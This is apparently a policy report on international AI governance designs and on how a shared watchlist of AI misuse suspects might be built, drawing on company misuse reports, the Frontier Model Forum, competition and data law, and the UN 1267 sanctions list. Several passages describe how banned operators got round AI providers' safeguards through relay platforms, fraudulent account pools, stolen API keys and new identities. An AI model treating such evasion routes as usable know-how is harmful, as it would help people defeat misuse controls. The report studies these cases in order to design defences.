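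States that stayed out could lose access to AI technology or compute. Members might also refuse AI imports from countries the organisation had not certified, much as they close their airspace to flights from places not certified by the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air travel. The partnership for spreading access could reward states for joining. This was an early version of a bargain that most later designs repeat, in which a state accepts supervision in return for technology. It puts pressure on governments, and it distinguishes between individual users only by whether their country has joined.

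The group doubted that such a body could keep up. International standards take a long time to write, and models that had been at the frontier a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. The group also cited estimates that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate it falls a hundredfold in four years, and a treaty can take that long to negotiate. In that time, a rule that limited access to a capability by restricting the chips needed to build it would lose much of its force.

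### Certifying states

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), a second paper from that year with some of the same authors, described one arrangement in detail. It proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries, a more definite task than that of the 2020 proposal of the same name. The organisation would agree on minimum standards for regulating AI and check whether each state's laws and regulators met them. It would not normally deal with companies, although a state without its own experts could ask it to monitor firms on the state's behalf.

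To earn a certificate, a state might have to require three kinds of licence. Developers would need one for each frontier model (the suggested definition is a model trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP). AI firms that used more than a certain amount of compute would need one too, as would data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A licensed data centre could not supply compute to an unlicensed firm or project, and it would have to report customers who trained frontier models or used them for high-risk purposes. National regulators would also control how people could use a model after its release.

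Participating states would ban imports of goods made with the help of AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export advanced chips to them. Normally each state is tempted to leave such bans to others and keep trading. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification, so a state that kept trading with uncertified countries would lose its own certificate. They admit that this could unravel if one very large market left, because others might follow to keep their trade.

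The import ban looks like the weakest part of the scheme. A customs officer can see where a car or an accounting program comes from, but not which AI model helped to design it. According to the proposal, trade law would permit such a ban because the main agreements make exceptions for protecting health and essential security interests, but this does not show that officials could apply it. Controls on chips would be easier to administer, since a chip is a physical product with few manufacturers.

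Certifying states, however, would let fewer secrets cross borders, since American regulators would inspect American firms and Chinese regulators would inspect Chinese ones. International inspectors who examine a leading laboratory could learn how to copy its models, and a rival government might place its own people among them. Because a state has an incentive to go easy on its own companies, the organisation would audit the regulators. The paper concedes that the organisation might still need some knowledge of frontier methods to write good standards, and that governments would sometimes refuse to share that knowledge.

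Certification is a blunt access rule because it applies to whole countries. A hospital in an uncertified country would lose access to AI goods and chips because of its government's failings, while a criminal in a certified country would face only whatever checks the national regulator had imposed. The American directive of June 2026 also classed people by country, but foreigners could do nothing to leave the restricted group. Under certification, a government could free its people from the restrictions by passing and enforcing the required laws. The scheme covers only civilian AI, not systems that states build for their armed forces or intelligence services.

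Trager and colleagues hoped that a global summit would begin the process and that governments would settle the organisation's structure within six months. Britain hosted such a summit at Bletchley Park that November, but the governments there did not agree to create the organisation.

### Withholding chips

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) follows the nuclear model more closely and proposes two institutions. An International AI Agency would write safety standards, monitor compliance and help spread the benefits of AI. It would look at national laws as well as firms and data centres, which it might eventually inspect. A Secure Chips Agreement borrows from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons. Its members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that the agency had not found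 compliant.

Belfield answers doubts about the nuclear comparison, like those of the UN's advisory body, by pointing out that the supply of AI chips is arguably more concentrated than that of nuclear equipment. Each type of equipment on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of nuclear exporters, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps in making an AI chip depend on one to three companies, concentrated in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. A handful of governments could therefore operate the agreement. It would not affect ordinary electronics, since it would cover fewer than one chip in 400,000.

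The agreement would build on existing export controls. Members would first give each advanced chip an identity number and record its owners in a registry, which could start with reports from just six companies. They would then make holders responsible for any chips that went missing, and carry out random audits. Inspectors might be able to check the location of later chips by sending each one a coded challenge and timing the reply, which would arrive slightly late if the chip had been moved from Europe to China. Members would withhold chips from states that did not take part in the agency only in the last stage. A state could not protect itself for long by stockpiling, because chips soon go out of date.

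Belfield thinks an agency is more likely to consist of American allies without China, because China objects to the existing chip controls, the United States and its allies fear espionage, and relations are generally poor. Leaving out one of the two leading AI countries would make the agreement easier to start but limit what it could do. Belfield also expects some smuggling, more effort by excluded countries to make their own chips, and resentment in states such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which buy many chips but did not yet have effective regulation of frontier AI. The reply to China's likely complaint is that American controls already cut it off, while the agreement would at least offer a way to regain access. That offer would have value only if the agency judged compliance on technical grounds, and an agency of American allies would have trouble convincing Beijing that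 it did.

The plan assumes that frontier models will keep needing huge clusters of chips, and Belfield says it would be much less attractive if training could be spread over many sites. There is already some evidence that this is possible. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite 2025 Google DeepMind research in which developers could train a large model with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between chips and lose little performance. Small, scattered clusters would be harder to find and easier to supply with smuggled chips. An export ban alone also does not cover chip rental, the gap that the American rule of November 2026 is meant to close.

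Belfield's most ambitious suggestion is that the United States, its allies and AI companies train frontier models in one joint project, under heavy security. An international body would then supply the models as well as regulate access to them, and the project's partners would have to agree on whom to serve.

### A halt led by the United States and China

The strictest of these designs comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligent AI to lead to human extinction unless governments intervene. Its November 2025 paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), contains a draft treaty that would stop the development of more capable general AI, possibly for decades. Existing models could stay in use, and work on specialised systems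 such as medical AI could continue.

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that every state could join. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would set policy by consensus, and either country could veto the decisions of a technical body that ran the agreement from day to day. In an emergency, the technical body's director could change the training limits alone for thirty days. They justify the two countries' control by arguing that no AI agreement can work without both. Other states would have much less say than they have in the General Assembly, and about as little as the allies had in June.

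The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is less than developers used for some leading open-weight models of 2025. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. To make these limits enforceable, the treaty would also require owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s, which are data-centre chips made by Nvidia, cost about $500,000 in 2025.

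The figure of 16 H100s is based on what someone could do with an undeclared cluster. Sixteen H100s working at half their maximum speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At that speed, a run of 10²² FLOP takes a week and one of 10²⁴ FLOP takes two years, which is probably too slow to be useful. But better algorithms have been cutting the operations needed for a given result by a factor of three each year. After three more years at that rate, the same result as the two-year run would take 27 days. The treaty would therefore restrict research as well as chips. Developers could train models above the lower limit only with methods on an "AI Technique Whitelist", which the technical body would maintain.

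Enforcing the research ban would involve identifying individual researchers. The technical body could have American and Chinese officials interview researchers to check that nobody was doing forbidden work, and it could monitor the employment of people who had worked on restricted subjects or were working on closely related ones. The authors think this is feasible because the group is small. They estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. They cite as a precedent a centre founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs.

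A register of this kind would list people, but no company would use it to refuse anyone a service. It would include researchers because of what they know, whether or not anyone suspected them of wrongdoing. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse this tracking, but they think an unrestrained race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more dangerously. Readers who think superintelligence is distant or controllable will think the harms of tracking researchers far outweigh the benefits.

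States outside the agreement would find it very hard to buy AI chips, because members would refuse to sell to them without a strong reason. They could still rent monitored chips in member countries, although possible further steps include a ban on such rentals and on the use of AI models from outside. Members could also turn to sanctions and ultimately to other ways of disrupting a dangerous project.

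The draft does not deal well with dangerous models that already exist. It concentrates on training, on the judgment that models as of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough for their use to speed up the creation of superintelligence. It warns that if a developer ever trained a model that could cause catastrophic harm in use, governments would have to control its use too, by more intrusive means. Mythos 5 is not known to be such a model, but the dispute of June 2026 was about who could use a finished model, so a halt to further training would not have settled it.

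### Who would host the body

Trager and colleagues considered whether the institution should be run by a UN agency, an independent non-profit organisation, or a partnership of governments with companies and other groups. They were unsure about the UN because the five permanent members of the Security Council have less in common on AI than on nuclear weapons, which all five want to keep from other states. A private body could avoid that disagreement, but it would have to work hard to be accepted as legitimate worldwide.

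The 2026 plans cover much the same range. OpenAI has proposed an international body and standards led by the United States, a candidate for UN Secretary-General has urged regulation on the nuclear model, and AI companies are planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Trager and colleagues cite an earlier statement by OpenAI's leaders, *Governance of Superintelligence* (May 2023), among the proposals for an AI counterpart of the IAEA.

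They had two main doubts about the IAEA model. The agency refers violations to the Security Council, where politics can delay a response, and states developed nuclear technology first, whereas companies and universities lead in AI. American-led standards could take effect sooner, because most of the leading companies are already subject to American law, but other countries would again depend on the US government's goodwill. An authority founded by companies would need no treaty, and its members would hold the records that show how people misuse models. However, it could bind only those members, and rivals that agree to refuse a customer may breach competition law. The companies would also have a large part in writing their own rules.

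Any of these hosts could write standards for models without identifying individual users. Keeping a watchlist would be a separate task that would require investigators and a way to hear complaints.

### Which designs need a list of names?

| Design | Who belongs | Who decides | What it restricts | What it lists | Those outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues, Compute Pause Button | States in a binding global regime | National regulators or an international body, with a council for chip exports | Large training runs, and the sale and rental of chips | Chips, controlled components, and people on "global watchlists" | Flagged buyers and customers lose chips or compute |
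| Ho and colleagues, Governance Organization | Governments, perhaps with companies and others | Left open | Unsafe development and use, possibly also chips | No list specified | May lose AI technology, compute or trade |
| Trager and colleagues, International AI Organization | Any state, perhaps after a small group starts it | A board for certification, national regulators for licences | Unlicensed models, firms and data centres | Certified states and licensed firms | Lose trade in AI goods and chips |
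| Belfield, agency and Secure Chips Agreement | Probably American allies, without China | The agency judges compliance and members control exports | Exports of the most advanced chips | Compliant states, and chips with their owners | Receive no large quantities of advanced chips |
| Scher and colleagues, halt on superintelligence | All states, led by the United States and China | A two-member council, each with a veto | Large training runs, unmonitored clusters and some research | Chip clusters, approved techniques and researchers' jobs | Members normally refuse to sell them chips, and may impose sanctions |

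The designs differ in how much they depend on a list of suspects. The International AI Organization would not need one, because a firm without a licence would get no compute whether or not anyone suspected it. The Secure Chips Agreement would not need one either, since it depends on how states behave and where chips are. The halt on superintelligence would require identifying researchers, but only to verify the research ban. The Compute Pause Button includes watchlists, but it could do without them for the largest training runs if every customer at that level had to obtain approval.

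These designs can do without a list of names because they cover a stage of AI development that has very few participants. Belfield expects the regulation of frontier training to involve only five to ten of the world's biggest companies. A regulator can examine each of those individually, but not everyone with an account on a popular AI model. Companies have to serve most of these users without much inquiry, and a watchlist is one of the few ways to stop a known offender from moving from one provider to the next.

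## How information about suspects would reach a shared list

A company that bans a dangerous user protects only its own service unless it tells other companies, or an authority that can tell them. American AI companies already share some of what they learn about misuse, mainly through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Most of this information is technical, such as a newly found jailbreak, and little of it would identify a person. This is partly because of the law, but also because the company often doesn't know who the person is.

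### What the company can see

In May 2026 one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants planned to alter how the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, spreads and evades immunity. Such work can serve vaccine research, but a military institute was going to do it. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), investigators connected the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not offer its models. The platform sent its traffic through American servers and used a service that kept no record of what its users typed.

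Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and shared its findings with the affected AI labs and with government authorities. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks it was using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. One company's ban wasn't enough, and a shared list of the old account names wouldn't have stopped the operator either.

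A developer can usually see an account's email address and payment method, the network addresses it connects from, and the timing and volume of its requests. It can also see the prompts and answers, unless it has agreed with the customer not to keep them. These records are more useful for linking accounts to each other than for linking an account to a person.

The best-known example concerns distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which would not necessarily look odd for one busy customer. The accounts stood out as a group because they sent near-identical requests and, in DeepSeek's case, shared payment methods and coordinated their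 timing. Using technical data attached to the requests, investigators identified particular researchers at DeepSeek and found matches with the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

The campaigns have since grown. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic moved to a second pool.

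The company was confident about three organisations but knew the real owners of very few of the 24,000 accounts. A watchlist built from the account names would have had thousands of useless entries. The investigation could have supplied three useful entries, but a customer opening a fraudulent account would not sign up under a name like "DeepSeek".

### Why the account holder may be the wrong suspect

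Some accounts used for abuse belong to victims. In one case Anthropic described in September, suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters stole a company's API key (a code that lets software use a model at the customer's expense) and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A report naming the account holder would have accused the company whose key was stolen.

Resellers cause a different problem. One relay passed on requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom used it to draft a grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Moonshot secretly forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude while those customers thought they were using its Kimi model. Anyone who judged them by the traffic would have accused them of evading a restriction they didn't know they had encountered.

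The company can ask users it suspects to prove who they are, and it bans those who fail. This protects the service but adds little to a watchlist, because users who refuse the check remain unidentified.

Even a correct identification may not show what the person intended. Besides the chikungunya and orthopoxvirus cases, the September report covers a researcher working on bird flu in mammals and two others who used Claude to study or redesign toxins. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries involved. It described the people as working scientists, did not assert that they meant harm, and said that identifying them could put them at risk of harm. It banned the accounts in both toxin cases for using Claude from an unsupported region, which is much easier to establish than intent to make a weapon.

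Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. If each ban put the account holder on the shared list, the list would mix state hackers with people who had broken a company's terms in smaller ways. Accounts within one group can also differ. Anthropic linked nine accounts to Russian freelancers building software for a drone swarm, but eight had been used only for ordinary freelance work.

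A ban is therefore a reason to investigate someone, and a listing would need a higher standard of proof.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. By May 2026 it had six members, with Amazon and Meta as the other two, and no Chinese developer among them. In March 2025 the members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks specific to frontier AI. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* sets out its three categories:

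- vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws, including jailbreaks and poisoned training data
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to frontier models or manipulate them, which can include information about "potential threat actors"
- capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks

Information in the second category could include a suspect's name, but the category is defined in terms of attacks on models. A developer stealing a model's abilities fits it well. A gang that uses a model to attack a hospital fits only if it also tampered with the model or got access it shouldn't have had. The gang would be at least as important to a watchlist as the developer.

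In the scheme's first year, members mostly shared technical material. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* mentions security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and reports that these helped members make their models safer. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Forum to detect distillation, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). This brought the exchange closer to naming suspects, because the aim was to catch particular competitors.

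Members may use the information they receive only for certain purposes. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine, including building profiles of threat actors and improving systems that detect misuse. Refusing a customer is not expressly among them, although a company that detects misuse will presumably act on it.

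The scheme can also carry personal data. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Privacy Notice*, most of the shared information does not relate to individuals, but in limited circumstances it may include online identifiers, users' prompts, the model's answers, and timestamps connected with suspected misuse. An online identifier can be enough to recognise a returning account without revealing its owner.

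A report made through the Forum goes from one company to its competitors. Neither the brief nor the privacy notice describes anyone who would decide whether an accusation against a user is true. This hardly matters for jailbreaks, because the company that receives one can test whether it works.

### The shared database of terrorist content

Technology companies have more experience sharing a list of forbidden content. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a joint database of terrorist images and videos in December 2016, and the following year they founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which now runs it. The database holds hashes, short digital fingerprints computed from each file. A member company that finds a terrorist video can add the video's hash, and other members can then check uploads against it without exchanging the video. Each company applies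 its own rules, so a match doesn't oblige it to remove the content.

The companies needed a common definition of terrorism, so at first they limited the database largely to groups on the UN Security Council's sanctions list. The terrorist groups on that list are overwhelmingly Islamist, so the database left out most far-right material. After a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019, the companies began adding footage of attacks by people with no link to a listed group. GIFCT later widened the database again to cover material such as attackers' manifestos. An AI watchlist that started from the sanctions lists would probably have the same gap and come under the same pressure to expand.

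Critics have objected most to the secrecy. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek called such arrangements "content cartels", in which a few large companies set the rules for many platforms and outsiders can't tell who made a mistake. Human Rights Watch warned in 2020 that platforms were deleting videos that could serve as evidence of war crimes. A news report or an activist's recording may contain the same footage as propaganda, and the hash does not record why someone posted it.

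These problems arose with files, which are comparatively easy to check. A reviewer with the original video can watch it again and withdraw a bad hash. To check a person's name, the reviewer would need the evidence that led a company to suspect that person. A wrong hash usually removes a piece of content, while a wrong name could cut someone off from every major AI service.

### Competition law and the Banks–Schiff bill

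An AI company can normally choose its own customers, but American competition law may treat a joint refusal by competitors to serve someone as an illegal boycott. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission told companies in 2014 that sharing information about cyber threats was unlikely to be illegal. But *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, points out that this assurance did not cover information that reveals business details or affects prices. Reports on distillation may include a lot of user data, so companies have been cautious about sharing them.

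On 23 July 2026, Republican Senator Jim Banks and Democratic Senator Adam Schiff introduced a bill to remove some of this risk. The US Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would protect companies that exchange information in good faith and solely to deal with a defined AI security risk. These security risks include theft or distillation by China and certain other countries, help with weapons of mass destruction or offensive cyber weapons, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and loss of control over an AI system. The bill does not list romance scams or ordinary fraud. Members of the House introduced a matching bill the same day, and FastDemocracy's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) shows no action on it since its referral to the Judiciary Committee.

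It is unclear whether the bill would permit a watchlist. If Google told OpenAI that a user had sought help with a biological weapon, and OpenAI checked its own records and closed an account, the protection for sharing information would probably apply. If all six Forum members agreed to cut off anyone that any member reported, the arrangement would look much more like a boycott, which that protection expressly excludes.

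Another clause would let companies agree to limit the "use" of AI if they first sent the Justice Department a written notice of the specific risk and the planned restriction. A joint refusal list might qualify, because the wording that excludes boycotts refers only to the clause on sharing information. Relying on that reading would be risky, though, because the sponsors' one-page summary, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026), lists boycotts among the things that stay illegal and makes no exception.

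The US Senate text of the bill also leaves the burden of proof on the companies. A company that was sued would have to show that it acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of its action had another purpose. This could be hard in distillation cases, because Moonshot and Alibaba sell models that compete with those of the Forum's members, and shutting them out is good for the members' business as well as for security. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop an arrangement that failed the test. But the notices to the Justice Department would be exempt from public disclosure, so a person the companies had refused could not use a freedom of information request to find out why.

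Supporters have a fair point that uncertainty discourages useful cooperation. Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026) names the Frontier Model Forum as one of the bodies through which companies could coordinate. Still, the companies started sharing technical data on distillation in April without the bill. The bill may matter more for sharing names, but even there it would settle only the question of American competition law, because it doesn't protect companies from privacy claims or change competition law in other countries.

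### Personal data across borders

When European data protection law applies, the Frontier Model Forum needs a legal basis for handling personal data. In its notice, the Forum cites a "legitimate interest" in making AI safe as one basis for sharing threat information, provided that the person's rights and interests do not outweigh it. For transfers to the United States, the Forum can rely on standard contractual clauses, which are contract terms approved by the European Commission.

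People can ask to see, correct or delete their data, and can complain to a regulator. The Forum may refuse a request if, among other things, it can't confirm that the data describes the person asking. Someone who appears in the records only as an account number and a network address may struggle to prove that. People also won't ask if they don't know that a report exists.

This legal basis is probably adequate for sharing a network address for a short time, but it is much weaker for keeping a lasting list of named suspects. Under Article 10 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, only official authorities may handle data about criminal convictions and offences, unless EU or national law specifically authorises others to do so. Lawyers may dispute whether a company's suspicion counts as data about an offence, but a list of suspected weapon-makers would be open to that challenge. The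 regulation's rules on transfers abroad also cover data sent to international organisations, so even a UN body would need safeguards before European companies could report to it.

China's Data Security Law also forbids organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. A Chinese AI company might therefore be unable to report a suspect to a list run by an international authority with police functions, even if it wanted to. A global list would need a treaty, or at least matching national laws, to deal with this.

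### What governments know and won't say

Governments may be able to supply the names that companies lack. When Anthropic found a group using Claude to spy on Ukrainian and European targets, it judged the activity consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. It knew one operator by an online handle. An intelligence agency might know his legal name and employer, but only because it had intercepted his messages or recruited a colleague, and listing him could alert him to that surveillance or informant.

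This makes agencies cautious even with companies in their own country. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what would most improve AI security. Better sharing of information and incidents ranked second in importance, after a national strategy for deterring attacks on AI. Gekker and colleagues also recommend that governments share classified threat intelligence with AI labs.

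Sharing secret evidence about a suspect is feasible when a government can give security clearances to a few employees of a domestic company. But a body open to every state would include the suspect's own government. An agency could submit a name and withhold the evidence, but the body would have to trust the agency or reject the name. Governments sometimes accuse organisations publicly, as American agencies did with six Chinese AI companies in September 2026, and they already tell one another about refused export licences. In both cases the government chooses how much to reveal.

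Information may flow more easily in the other direction. AI companies now see activity that governments and UN investigators used to piece together from recovered weapons and public sources. In a 30-day sweep of accounts associated with adversarial state institutions, Anthropic found about 35 separate biological research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, so a government that received all of them would have to be careful about treating them as leads.

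### Proposals for an AI information-sharing centre

Banks, electricity companies and hospitals already share warnings about cyberattacks through information sharing and analysis centres, or ISACs. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a similar centre for AI. The Department of Homeland Security would set it up with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the White House's national cyber director, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Seven months later, an official said the centre was still the subject of an "ongoing policy dialogue" and had no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

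The proposals differ in whom the centre would connect. Banerjee and Aarne's *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes that frontier developers and national security agencies exchange threat intelligence through it, which could help with the missing names. A separate group that the White House announced in July 2026 links AI developers with providers of essential services. It deals with the software flaws that advanced models discover (Insurance Journal, *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026), so its members mainly need to know what to repair.

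Companies may hold back from any such centre if taking part exposes them to lawsuits or penalties. A new federal council for sharing threats to critical infrastructure lacks the liability protection that its predecessor offered, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if a voluntary report can trigger a legal duty to report the same event to a regulator. The warning is plausible, though it also serves the companies' interests. A watchlist would make the consequences of sharing more serious, because an early and uncertain warning could lead to a formal accusation.

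All these centres are American. They could become national contact points for an international list, but other countries would need counterparts, and somebody would have to decide which of them to trust.

### From a technical sign to a name

In a case from April 2026, a Chinese app studio used Claude to run thousands of fake personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people on dating apps. Anthropic published the studio's web domains and a network address so that anyone could look for them. It gave the app publishers' identities only to Apple and Google, whose stores carried the apps.

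A company can search its own logs for a network address and watch what the matching accounts do before it acts. If the address turns out to be harmless, the company can drop it with little damage. Sharing a name accuses somebody, and another company can't check the accusation without the original evidence. But technical signs such as network addresses go out of date quickly; the chikungunya platform returned within days. The name of the firm or institute behind an operation stays useful for longer, which is the best reason to do the extra work of establishing it.

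A public body would first need investigators who could identify the people behind suspicious accounts. A company can see that a payment card looks stolen, but it can't force the bank to disclose who used it or a reseller to hand over its customer records. National police and regulators often can, so an international body would depend on them unless states gave it powers of its own. It would also need legal authority to hold personal data from many countries and a secure way to receive intelligence.

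The body keeping the list would also have to record where each piece of information came from. If Anthropic reports an account and OpenAI bans a similar one because of that report, the report and the ban look like independent evidence when there is only one source. This risk grows as companies share more. The body would need to ask what each company saw for itself, and to treat a company's reports about its commercial rivals with particular care.

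Finally, a shared list would need a way to retract reports. If a company discovers that a supposed attacker was the victim of a stolen key, every company that received the report would need to know, as would any government that copied the name into its own files.

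## How names would be added and removed

A company can close an account on suspicion alone, but an international listing would make every company refuse the same person, so someone has to test the suspicion first and be able to undo mistakes. The UN Security Council has more than twenty years' experience with a list that has similar effects in banking and travel. It covers people and groups linked to Al-Qaida and ISIL (also known as Da'esh or Islamic State). The list goes back to Resolution 1267 of 1999, which the Council aimed at the Taliban for sheltering Osama bin Laden and later extended to Al-Qaida's supporters everywhere. A committee of all fifteen Council members maintains the list.

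In late 2025 the list had about 250 people and just under 90 groups, companies and charities. The committee added two men on 26 March 2026 and gave one of them the number QDi.438, according to the UN Security Council's *Security Council ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Adds One Entry* (2026) and a companion release of the same day. The UN Security Council (2026) announced another addition on 30 March. The committee has evidently removed many names, since the numbers for individuals run past 430 but only about 250 people remain. For the first ten years, though, a listed person had nobody independent to ask for removal.

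### From a government's proposal to a worldwide duty

Under the UN Security Council's *Guidelines of the Committee for the Conduct of Its Work* (2023), only a state can propose a name. The Council kept the main steps when it renewed the regime in 2024. If an AI list worked the same way, a company would have to persuade a government to propose a name. This would be useful because someone other than the accuser would look at the evidence, but it would also let a government withhold reports about its own laboratories.

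The proposing state should, where possible, first ask the person's home state what it knows about them. The proposing state then fills in a standard form with the person's names, aliases, date and place of birth, passport numbers, addresses and, if available, photographs. An AI company that knows a suspect only by an email address and a stolen payment card could not complete the form.

The proposing state submits a statement of case with the form, explaining why the person meets the criteria. The statement describes the person's relevant acts, any connections with names already on the list, and the kind of evidence supporting the case, such as intelligence, court records or a confession. The state may mark parts of the statement as confidential. It may also keep its identity secret, in which case the listed person never learns which government made the accusation.

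The committee lists people and organizations for association with ISIL or Al-Qaida. The United Nations' *For Future Petitioners* gives examples such as financing, planning, facilitating, preparing or carrying out either group's activities. Recruiting for either group or supplying it with arms also counts. The committee doesn't need a conviction or even a criminal charge, because it regards the sanctions as preventive.

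An AI list could have the same preventive purpose, but it could not use the same test. "Associated with Al-Qaida" has a fairly definite meaning because the Council has already decided that Al-Qaida is a threat. A lone user who asks a model about viruses may not be associated with any organisation. The drafters would instead have to describe forbidden conduct, such as trying to get a model's help in making a biological weapon, and decide how to distinguish it from vaccine research.

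Committee members have ten full working days to consider a proposal, and the chair can shorten this in an emergency. If nobody objects, the name goes on the list. Nobody has to vote for it, so a delegation with no interest in the person can let a listing through without reading much of the file.

A single objection blocks the listing, though a member can still take the matter to the full Council. A member can also place a "hold" to get more time. Unless a resolution sets a different limit, the proposal succeeds automatically if it is still pending after six months, or after nine in extraordinary circumstances. China used holds and objections for years to keep Masood Azhar off the list, and dropped its opposition only in May 2019. Azhar led Jaish-e-Mohammed, a Pakistani militant group that had been on the list since 2001. If members could disagree for years about the leader of a listed group,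 the United States and China would be unlikely to agree on a listing that rested on a disputed reading of chat logs.

Once the committee agrees, the UN publishes the name by the end of the next working day, with a short summary of the reasons. Within three working days, it asks Interpol to circulate a special notice and writes to the states where the person lives and is a citizen. Those states are supposed to tell the person. The Ombudsperson, who handles requests for removal, is also supposed to tell them if their address is known.

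All of this happens after the decision, and the committee hears nothing from the person before listing him. Richard Malanjum, who became Ombudsperson in 2022, acknowledges in *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson* (2024) that the person therefore "has not been accorded due process at the time of his listing".

Every state must then freeze the person's assets, keep them from entering or crossing its territory, and stop arms from reaching them. The Council reaffirmed in Resolution 2734 (published in draft as UN Security Council, *United States of America*, 2024) that this duty applies whatever the person's nationality or residence. Some states act on a new name much faster than others.

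The freeze has exceptions. A state can release money for food, rent, medicine or a lawyer after notifying the committee, unless all fifteen members oppose it within three working days. Other expenses need the agreement of every member. An AI list could easily include similar exceptions, since companies already know how to serve a user while blocking some subjects. A listed biologist could still use AI for translation and accounting, while the company blocked questions about pathogens.

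For much of 2026, the committee has also had no chair to manage listing and delisting requests, because Council members could not agree on who should lead any of their sanctions committees. According to Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), the cause was a dispute over whether the committee on Iran still exists. China and Russia don't accept that it does, while France, Britain and the United States insist that it does. The members still had no agreement in August, and fifteen elected and incoming members called the delay the longest in the Council's history, according to The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (2026).

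The Council's monthly presidents filled in, but only for urgent duties. These included new listings and exemptions, and names were added in March. Anyone designing an AI list under the Council should expect similar interruptions from disputes unrelated to AI.

### Getting off the list

Any state can ask the committee to remove a name, but one member's objection is normally enough to keep it on the list. Until 2009, a listed person's best options were to find a government willing to make the request, or to send a request to a UN office that passed it on to governments. In December of that year, the Council created the Ombudsperson in Resolution 1904.

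The Ombudsperson collects information from the states involved, questions the petitioner, usually in person, and writes a report with a recommendation. At first the report only set out the main arguments for the committee, and a single member's objection could still keep the name on the list. In Resolution 1989 of June 2011, the Security Council added the recommendation and made it hard to reject. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the name comes off the list 60 days after the chair circulates the request, unless all fifteen members object in writing or one of them asks for the question to go to the Security Council. If it goes to the Council, the sanctions stay until the Council decides. The veto would presumably apply there, so a permanent member may still be able to keep a name on the list. None had done so this way by May 2024, when the United Nations reported that the committee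 had never overturned a recommendation.

On paper, it is easier to leave the list than to join it. Any one member can block an addition, but blocking a removal that the Ombudsperson supports requires all members to agree or a referral to the Council.

By 26 September 2024 the Ombudsperson had accepted 111 petitions. The committee had decided 102 of them, granting 71 and refusing 31, according to Malanjum's letter. The successful petitions took 66 people and 28 organisations off the list. In June 2025 the committee removed another name following the Ombudsperson's report, according to the UN Security Council's *Security Council ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry* (2025).

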